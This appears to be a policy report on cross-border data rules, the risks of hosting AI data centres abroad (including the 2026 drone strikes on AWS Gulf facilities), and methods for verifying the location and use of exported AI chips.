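The US Justice Department phased in its Data Security Program. Until 8 July 2025 it gave low priority to civil cases against companies that were trying in good faith to comply, and the duties to audit and to vet business partners began only in October. Cooley's *October 6 Compliance Deadline for DOJ's Data Security Program* (2025) states that American companies at least 25 percent owned by a country of concern had to file their first reports on certain cloud contracts by March 2026.

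Lawyers writing on LexBlog predicted a published enforcement action in 2025, but acknowledged near the end of the year that there had been none. In August 2026 Licata wrote that the program had "largely remained inert" and called for its first civil cases. The administration requested no money for it in the 2027 budget, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata helped run the program and wants Congress to write it into law, so he has reason to stress its neglect. But his account is consistent with the department's own page, which lists no guidance later than September 2025.

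Private lawyers have moved faster. Best Law Firms describes two class actions from September 2025 that accuse advertising companies of intercepting users' data and passing it on in breach of the rule. The plaintiffs sued under an older law on electronic communications.

Licata cites California filings in which 33 data brokers disclosed selling or sharing data in 2025 with buyers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, all countries the program targets. Some of these deals may have been legal, since the program began only in April and permits small volumes. A separate 2024 statute, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, also bars many brokers from selling sensitive data to those four countries, so either the commission or the agency that runs the program could start by investigating the 33 brokers.

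### China's approval system

China controls data transfers to all foreign countries, including friendly ones. Its main laws are the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and two laws from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. They protect individuals' privacy against companies and also protect the state and the economy against foreign governments. They give officials wide discretion to decide what is dangerous.

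China's restrictions center on "important data", which could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. The category extends beyond personal data. For example, China's 2021 rules for the car industry count data on traffic around military sites and on the operation of charging networks as important data.

To send important data abroad, a company must first pass a security assessment. It reviews the risks itself and then applies to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which considers the kind and amount of data, the recipient's safeguards, and the law of the country where the data is going. Large transfers of personal data need the same approval. The administration raised the thresholds in March 2024, and they now count the people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

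| Data leaving China | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Important data, any amount | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data on more than 1 million people | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data on more than 10,000 people | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal data on up to 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
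| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of these procedures |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, face stricter rules. They must store in China the personal and important data they gather there, and generally need an assessment to export any of it.

The 2024 changes relaxed the rules, as foreign companies had been asking. They exempted data needed to book a hotel abroad, ship a parcel or manage staff. A company may also now assume that its data is not "important" unless a regulator has told it otherwise or publicly designated the data as important. Free-trade zones can list the data that still needs approval and allow the rest to be exported without it.

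Regulators can punish companies severely when they see a security threat. The ride-hailing company Didi, which held data on the journeys of hundreds of millions of people, sold shares in New York in June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review, and a year after that it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). The regulator said Didi's handling of data had seriously affected national security but didn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how much it was motivated by concern about foreign access and how much by a wish to control a powerful company.

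China and the United States worry about similar kinds of data, including genetic data and records of officials' movements. An American company mostly judges for itself whether a deal is legal and risks a penalty if it is wrong, whereas a Chinese company must wait for official approval of a large transfer, even to a country that Beijing trusts.

### Europe's privacy rules and sovereign clouds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, protects individuals against misuse of their personal data by companies or states. Personal data can leave the EU freely for countries whose protections the European Commission considers adequate. Exporters sending it elsewhere normally need safeguards such as approved contract terms.

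The EU's limits on data transfers are privacy law, but they have had consequences for espionage. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data too freely and Europeans had no proper remedy in court. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for continuing to send data there. A new arrangement began that year, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

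The Irish regulator also fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data on servers outside China. European law thus treats remote access to data as a transfer, whereas American export law long did not treat remote access to computing power as one.

Licata argues that privacy law can't meet the security threat because it relies on individual choices, while a foreign state can buy data in aggregate. This is a fair objection to the consumer privacy laws of American states, but a weaker one to the GDPR, which limits transfers whatever users have agreed to. However, the GDPR exempts truly anonymous data, which the American program covers. Enforcement in Europe was evidently poor too, since European law already applied to apps that collected people's locations in Germany when WIRED bought the Büchel data.

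More recently, European governments have turned to "cloud sovereignty", the idea that sensitive data should be held by providers that foreign governments can't command. France's SecNumCloud certificate requires storage in the EU and limits non-European shareholders to 24 percent each and 39 percent together. The main worry is an American court order or a cut-off of service, and storing data in Europe doesn't remove either risk if the provider is American-owned.

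### The dispute over data localisation

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015, and India's central bank has required it for payment records since 2018. But the presidential order behind the American program expressly ruled out a general requirement to keep Americans' data in the United States.

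Governments have some good security reasons for localisation. Their own courts and inspectors can reach a local data centre, and a foreign government has more trouble seizing its data or cutting off access. But storing data locally does little to stop hackers. In 2015 the United States disclosed that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the records of about 22 million people, including background investigations for security clearances, from the government's own personnel agency.

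Storing all data inside the country can even be dangerous. Ukrainian law once barred government bodies from storing data in the public cloud. Parliament changed the law about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and officials then copied vital registers to servers abroad, out of range of Russian missiles.

Localisation also costs money, since a company that could serve ten countries from one data centre may have to build or rent in each. Small countries suffer most, because few providers will build there. Banks that look for fraud across borders and researchers who study patients from many countries lose some of the data they need. In an authoritarian state, local storage also makes it easier for the police to read people's messages.

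The US government uses several of these arguments abroad. A State Department cable seen by Reuters, dated 18 February 2026 and signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, told diplomats to lobby against foreign limits on how American technology companies handle data. CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes the cable as warning that such laws would raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and enable censorship. The cable called the GDPR unnecessarily burdensome. It also accused China, with little detail, of using infrastructure projects to gain access to other countries' data.

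Diplomats were to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum instead, which the United States, Japan and others set up in 2022 to support data flows with privacy protections. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert who once sat on a board overseeing his country's intelligence services, said that Washington was now "demanding that Europeans disregard their own data privacy regulations".

American officials can defend the difference between localisation laws and their own restrictions. The Data Security Program restricts data flows to six countries and leaves trade with others mostly alone, whereas a localisation law usually shuts out friendly and hostile countries alike. This defence is less persuasive to Europeans because they don't trust American agencies with their data, and the EU's highest court has found reasons for that distrust. Open flows also bring business to American cloud companies,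 whatever the effect on security. The United States has a stronger case against Russian-style storage laws than against the GDPR, which lets data leave the EU when it will be protected.

Trade law only partly limits how states can restrict data flows. In their 2020 trade agreement, the United States, Mexico and Canada promised, with exceptions, not to require companies to store data locally as a condition of doing business. The United States sought similar promises at the World Trade Organization (WTO) until October 2023, when the Biden administration withdrew its support so that it would have more room to regulate technology companies at home.

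The WTO's agreement on services has separate exceptions for privacy and security. The security exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in listed circumstances that include war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel interpreted the matching clause for goods in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine. It held that governments don't have unlimited freedom to invoke the clause, because panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to it. The United States has always insisted that each state decides this for itself, and in 2022 it rejected a panel ruling against its metal tariffs on that ground.

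A ban on selling soldiers' locations to Iran would easily pass the 2019 test. A rule that keeps all citizens' shopping records at home would be harder to justify on security grounds, and a government defending it would do better to rely on the privacy exception. The losing side could stall either case by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019.

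## What follows when a country's computing capacity lies in another country?

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone came down nearby. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran the day before, and Iran was firing at targets across the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first known military operation to deliberately target commercial data centres.

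Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate enough that customers' services can normally keep running if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline at once. Some banking, payment and food-delivery apps stopped working.

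In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). In March Abuwasel's *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026) had counted one impaired zone in Bahrain. By September Amazon was reporting damage to several, more than its services were designed to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Most customers had recovered by restoring backups in other regions. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the episode as a challenge to data localisation, since a customer who keeps every copy in one country can lose them all. Amazon is replacing the equipment but has given no date for restoring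 service (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used them. They suggest that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and warn companies that support American forces.

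### When may an army attack a data centre?

The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks on civilian objects. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that runs one side's targeting software would meet this test, but one that holds only park rangers' personnel files would not.

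An Amazon data centre can be a lawful target only if that particular building serves the armed forces or is about to, even though the company sells cloud services to the Pentagon. No public evidence shows that any military used these three Gulf data centres. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, so storage in a commercial Gulf data centre seems unlikely. Running AI there is more plausible, because forces in the region would get faster answers from nearby machines.

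An army must establish what a building is used for before striking it and, if in doubt, must presume that it is civilian. Iran's stated reason for the attacks therefore counts against it. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, considers the attacks likely war crimes, while Just Security's analysis finds too little public information for a firm verdict.

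If a data centre hosts both an army's command system and a hospital's records, the whole building becomes a military objective once the military use meets the legal test. The attacker still may not strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments and lawyers disagree about which harm counts. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single target, so they don't count damage to the hospital's servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it, and would require the attacker to consider less destructive means, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone.

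Both views count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, for instance among patients who lose critical care, but not the inconvenience to people who can't reach their bank accounts. If the army has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one copy brings less advantage and so justifies less civilian harm.

The defending side must also take feasible steps to keep civilians away from military targets. South Korea stores sensitive defence documents in a separate military data centre, so North Korean attacks on it did not affect civilian services. UNIDIR also warns that cloud companies can spread a military's work across neutral countries, which would give an enemy a reason to strike those countries too.

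### The owner's risks

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out four risks the United States runs when its companies build advanced AI data centres abroad. It is the first paper in a research project funded by Google's charitable arm, and it does not yet estimate how likely the risks are.

The first risk is theft. One building may contain model weights, training data and thousands of valuable chips, and a foreign intelligence service or a bribed employee could copy the files or tamper with the systems. Thieves could also take the chips. Nvidia's H100s are small enough to smuggle, whereas the WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, is about the size of a dinner plate and much harder to steal.

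Another risk is that the host government may be able to legally order a company to disclose data or change its operations. The company's home government has similar powers. For example, the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that American companies store anywhere in the world (Gupta, 2026, *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*). An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to both the US and Emirati governments.

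Brookings also warns of long-term dependency. Data centres are expensive to build and slow to replace, so a host could use them as leverage in a dispute, and the United States might take on new military commitments to protect them. Physical attack is the remaining risk. Owners can build underground or install air defences, but both are costly and may not stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. Promises from the host government offer little protection against attack by a third country.

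These risks depend on what the data centre does. Companies have a technical reason to run finished models near their users, since shorter distances mean faster answers. Training can take place almost anywhere, so a company that trains models abroad is probably looking for electricity, money or quicker permits. All three can be hard to get in the United States, where a grid connection can take years and some counties have halted new construction. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Nie Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) favours partnerships with other countries as the solution.

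### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 Donald Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build advanced AI data centres. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, 5 gigawatts would power about 4 million H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is working with Nvidia and other American companies to build a 1-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

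Chip deliveries have lagged behind the announced plans. According to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026), the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain in November 2025. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the authorisation covered less than 6 percent of that number.

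The UAE then got much better terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies are G42, its affiliate Core42, and American firms including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that is outside the multilateral export-control regimes. Saudi Arabia isn't in the group.

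The rule addresses some of the risks Brookings raised. G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies. If they don't, they must apply to keep their status, which the law firm Steptoe says expires automatically on that date unless BIS decides otherwise. Becoming American would bring the companies more firmly under US law, though their buildings would stay under Emirati law. The restrictions on forbidden users and uses still apply after approval. The November 2026 control on renting to Chinese companies is in the same part of the regulations, so it would apparently still apply to G42.

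Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objected that the administration was favouring G42 despite reported concerns about diversion to China. She also pointed out that the Emirati royal behind the company had bought 49 percent of a Trump cryptocurrency business. BIS justified the rule partly by citing the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investment of over $1 trillion in the United States. This looks like the leverage Brookings worries about, although the UAE gained much of it through its military role and its money before the campus opened.

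The threat of attack has already affected plans for the Stargate UAE campus. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named the campus as a target and showed it on a map next to an air base used by American aircraft. By September the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, fortified sites, according to a Reuters report described in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Spreading out the chips would make them harder to destroy, but also harder to use together for a large training run.

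Construction has continued in the meantime. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished two buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus and engineers are preparing them for use. The buildings will provide the campus's first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned total. In Saudi Arabia, Humain aims for more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In October it agreed with Nvidia to develop up to 84 megawatts in the kingdom, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of those are for an unnamed American customer.

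Jensen Huang personally promoted the Gulf deals, so his departure from Nvidia in November has added some uncertainty. Analysts Hancock interviewed expect Nvidia to honour its contracts but announce fewer new ones. The larger question for Gulf governments is whether Washington will approve enough chips to fill the planned buildings.

### How a supplier can cut off a customer

When a country imports its chips or rents its computing power, the supplier's government can require a licence for new chips, then refuse it or take a long time to decide. It can impose this requirement at short notice. Morrison Foerster notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security filed its rule extending chip licensing to Brazil, Singapore and three other countries on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Chips already in place keep working, but their owner may struggle to replace them or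 add more.

Cloud services can stop much faster, because the provider only has to disable an account. In the best-documented military case, Microsoft cut off some services in 2025 to Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that had stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to Just Security's analysis, the data was reportedly in the Netherlands. An American company could therefore use its own terms of service to withdraw an Israeli unit's access to computers on Dutch territory. Israel also bought cloud services from Amazon, which probably reduced the effect of the cutoff.

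Sometimes the supplier's government asks for the withdrawal. In 2026 the American satellite company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Gupta also cites the Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection in 2022 near Crimea, where Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service. This wasn't quite a withdrawal, but Ukraine could not overrule him.

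A company that provides an AI model over the internet can also close a customer's account. Gupta suggests that it could instead quietly weaken the service, by slowing the answers or substituting an older model, and blame a technical fault. This is technically easy and would be hard to prove, but Gupta gives no example of it happening. Customers can avoid the problem by running a model with published weights on their own machines, if they accept the performance such models offer.

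Gupta wants contracts that forbid providers from withdrawing service unilaterally during a conflict and require them to disclose important changes to a model. Such contracts would help a state defending itself against invasion, but a ban on withdrawal might also have forced Microsoft to keep serving Unit 8200 after finding a breach of its terms. Requiring notice and time to move data, with an exception for serious abuse, would be more reasonable. Even then, a contract with an American company can't override an American export ban.

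### Who has the computing power?

The United States and China together have about 90 percent of the world's computing power, according to Carnegie Endowment researchers whom Gupta quotes. This matches the 2025 estimate given earlier. Both figures are rough because companies don't publish full inventories and governments keep some systems secret. In 2025, Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

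A country's share of computing power also depends on whether one counts the machines on its territory, those its companies own or those it can use. Stargate UAE will add to the UAE's total by location, but American companies will use much of its capacity. India, by contrast, runs 90 percent of its AI computing on American servers, Gupta reports. The government's IndiaAI Mission has installed more than 38,000 AI chips, all foreign, which is not many more than the United States authorised for the Gulf companies in a single day.

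### What dependent states can do

Many governments have responded by building national data centres, often under the name "sovereign AI". A government that owns the building and employs the staff can keep its data away from foreign cloud companies, and no foreign provider can close its account. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, but its project to build a national model runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, which it leases from Korean cloud companies. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, also uses Nvidia chips.

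Replacing those chips is far harder than replacing a cloud provider. A country would need a competitive chip design and software that developers are willing to use, and even then it would normally rely on TSMC, which depends on American tools, to make the chips. A national data centre therefore protects much better against a sudden loss of service than against a long embargo, and it remains vulnerable to bombing.

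A government can divide its computing among several suppliers. If one cloud company fails or withdraws, the government can keep working with the others, provided it has already copied its data and adapted its software. This does little to protect against a US government decision to restrict access if all the suppliers are American. Adding a Chinese supplier would reduce that risk but create others. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's security services, and using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules.

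Countries can also share capacity with allies. Estonia keeps copies of vital government data in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that remains under Estonian control. This protects against the kind of loss Amazon's customers suffered in Bahrain. The European Union pools money for supercomputers that researchers from different member states can use. A small country gets access to a larger machine than it could afford alone, but it has to trust its partners to keep their promises in a crisis, when they may want the capacity themselves.

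India has joined Pax Silica, a broader arrangement in which the United States coordinates policy with its partners on everything from minerals to finished AI systems. When India signed the declaration in February 2026, an American official presented it as a rejection of "weaponized dependency". Gupta considers it managed dependency, on terms set in Washington. Both could be right, since the arrangement might make India's supplies more secure while leaving the most important decisions to the United States.

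Some states can bargain with resources or products that others need. China has done so most successfully. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, chips and weapons, then suspended them weeks later as part of the trade truce with Washington. South Korea has high-bandwidth memory and the Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, but both countries would damage their own companies and alliances if they withheld these goods from the United States. The Gulf states have used energy and investment to get chips. Countries without a scarce resource have much less to offer, so Gupta urges middle powers to negotiate as a bloc.

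### America's offer to its partners

The United States wants its partners to buy American technology. A July 2025 presidential order set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, cloud services and models. The argument is that partners might otherwise buy from China, and it resembles Huang's case for selling chips to China. Exports also let the United States apply its security rules to partners' data centres. The case for the UAE agreement is partly military, since BIS expects better-equipped Emirati forces to support American interests in the region.

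Partners get more advanced chips than they could make themselves, and much sooner. But they worry about lock-in, because the longer they use the American package, the more it costs to leave. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, officials store years of records with one cloud company, and staff learn its tools. A supplier can then raise prices, and its government can add conditions. In November, for example, BIS told data centres in Malaysia that they might need a licence to keep serving existing Chinese customers.

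The American programme can't fully remove this worry. US officials are willing to export advanced chips partly because they can control who uses them later, and that control is part of what partners fear. Officials could still make the offer more attractive by publishing the conditions in advance, giving existing customers longer notice of changes and letting partners keep usable copies of their data and models elsewhere.

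## How can an exporting state check where its chips are and who uses them?

American officials can control how exported chips are used only if they can find out what happens to them after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian company receives 500 accelerators under a US licence. A year later, the chips could be in Shenzhen. They could still be in Malaysia but rented to a Chinese group through a company that hides its owner. Or an approved tenant could be using them for something the licence forbids, such as military intelligence.

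An inspector can confirm where chips are by checking their serial numbers, but this doesn't show who is logged in to them. A tenant's company records also don't show what it is computing. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) therefore sort ten methods by whether they check a chip's location, user or use. They chose methods that could be working within about a year.

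| Question | Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Export documentation checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Where is the chip? | On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Where is the chip? | Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive (set-up only) |
| Where is the chip? | Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
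| Where is the chip? | Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Where is the chip? | Location by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Who uses it? | Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Who uses it? | Audits of KYC checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| For what? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
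| For what? | Audits of computing supplied by cloud providers | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

"High" means even a well-funded buyer linked to a state would find the method hard to evade. "Low" means a moderately resourced cheat could defeat it alone. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement and aren't based on tests.

### Records, inspectors and cameras

An auditor checks documents by picking some chips at random and tracing them from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor compares the licence, invoice and customs filing, then the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's log. If the licence covers 500 chips and the warehouse recorded 420, someone has to explain the other 80.

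Document checks are most useful for American companies' direct sales. Smugglers can forge documents, and many chips pass through several companies. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others through server makers such as Dell, or through distributors that supply small resellers around the world. Nvidia isn't liable for a reseller's actions unless it knew, in the broad legal sense, of a plan to divert the chips. Resellers are still bound by American law, but BIS may need a foreign government's help to see their records.

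An exporting state can send an inspector to the data centre. Before the visit, the data centre supplies its licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. The inspector compares a random sample of chips with the list, checks that the equipment works, photographs it and files a report. The inspector needs an accurate record of what should be there, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often lacks one. Its files show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many the buyer still has. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventories and report twice a year, but most buyers have no such duty. Inspectors also cannot visit an undeclared site until they know it exists.

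In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the staff who meet the inspectors. They also suggest having a switched-on chip identify itself cryptographically, since a serial number is easier to fake.

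An exporting state can check chips by video, which costs less than sending inspectors. A data centre can install fixed cameras, each in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the auditor should ask the employee to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

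BIS could also ask owners to submit some of their chips for inspection. It would choose serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would check and return them. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

The chance of detecting secret sales depends on the share of chips that are missing. If the owner of a large data centre has secretly sold 10 percent of its chips, a request for 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the owner has sold only 1 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent, and BIS would have to request about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent.

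Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, but their evidence comes from 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or roughly five. A single request for 20 chips would be four times the centre's yearly replacements. The burden would be small if BIS spread a few requests over many owners. That would help it estimate the overall rate of diversion but would rarely catch a particular offender. BIS would also need trained embassy staff and a chip registry, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

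### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. The verifier runs trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. When the answer arrives, the landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. The number is different each time, so nobody can record an answer and reuse it.

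No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds places the chip within 600 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra, but it can't be in China. Data centres closer to China need a tighter limit. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark in under a millisecond to show it isn't in China.

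A slow reply does not show that a chip is far away. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be 6,000 kilometres away, or it could be in the next building on a congested network. Officials can therefore use reply times to rule out diversion but not to prove it. Repeated slow replies would be a reason to arrange a video check or a visit.

The 600-kilometre limit is conservative because signals in ordinary glass fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum. In practice, a 4-millisecond reply usually means the chip is within 400 kilometres. A verifier could draw the smaller circle, but a cheater with an unusually fast connection could then make a chip appear closer than it is. Even the larger circle is reliable only if the landmark reports accurately and the chip's key stays secret. Avellar and Grunewald would add a registry of where each chip should be and put many landmarks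 near countries with a high risk of diversion.

The chip needs secure storage for its key, software that responds to the landmark, and a network connection. Nvidia's H100 already has suitable security hardware, so a manufacturer could add the rest by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. Nvidia could easily afford the system under either of two cost estimates. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same underlying study for a total below $1 million over several years.

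The method doesn't work until someone installs the chip and connects it. If a crate disappears between Taiwan and Malaysia, its chips never respond, and BIS can't tell whether they are in storage, broken or in China. BIS could partly address this by requiring owners to connect every chip by a set date and investigating any that aren't connected by then.

### Checking customers and their uses

Exporters already ask customers for a business address, financial statements and similar information. For riskier sales, Avellar and Grunewald want them to find out who owns the customer, who its directors are and where it will install the chips. The exporter would compare these names with American blacklists, using commercial software that searches company registers for hidden links. The results depend on how accurate and complete the registers are. The check also takes place before the sale, so it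 won't reveal later changes in ownership.

An outside auditor could then confirm that the exporter had done these checks and hadn't avoided awkward questions. BIS could compare the auditors' reports with shipping records and look for large customers with no report.

An auditor can check the declared use by comparing it with the customer's business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips should attract questions. But a determined buyer can set up a company whose stated business would justify the order, and some of the most dangerous work may not need unusually large amounts of computing.

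Cloud providers can measure how much computing they supply to each customer:

total operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed performs about 10²⁴ operations. The provider knows the number of chips and the rental time from its bills, but it may have to estimate the share of peak speed from power use or assume a standard figure. If the true share were 20 percent, the total would be half as large.

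An auditor could use the same records to check a quota like the one ChangHee Kim proposes, or the capacity limit in the November 2026 control. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud, to catch those who split their work among several providers.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on H100 chips that uses signal delays to check a chip's location. Nvidia is developing its own version, which measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. However, Nvidia's software is optional, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

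The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, by Foster's account, they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. But the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

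The trade associations also want proof that the technology works worldwide before the government requires it. The Center for AI Safety objects that nobody can prove this without first deploying it widely. Regulators could start with new chips sent to a few high-risk countries, which would provide evidence without risking every customer's equipment.

The March version of the bill doesn't require pings, despite the debate over them. The Commerce Department could instead accept periodic inspections or, according to Newsroom America, statements from the companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might have time to hide a violation. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording does seem to let the department decide whether inspections are random.

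The deadlines have also become longer. The 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The March 2026 version gives it a year, as does the text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June. The department could take up to two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not be compulsory until four years after the bill becomes law.

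Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to include the bill in the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times. House Republicans released the defence bill's text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it would require businesses to track their chips and the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. The remote access provision would write something like the November control into law, so a later administration couldn't simply drop it, even though the Remote Access Security Act itself isn't in the package. If Congress passes the defence bill this month and keeps the one-year deadline, companies may not have to secure exported chips until December 2027.

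### Chips that need a licence to run

If BIS learns that a chip is in China, the chip still works. Some engineers therefore want to build export controls into the hardware. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing computing by how close they are to use, and finds that those that would act on the chip itself are mostly the least ready:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections, cloud billing records, power monitoring |
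| Near-term | Location by signal delay, chip registries, remote identification with existing security hardware |
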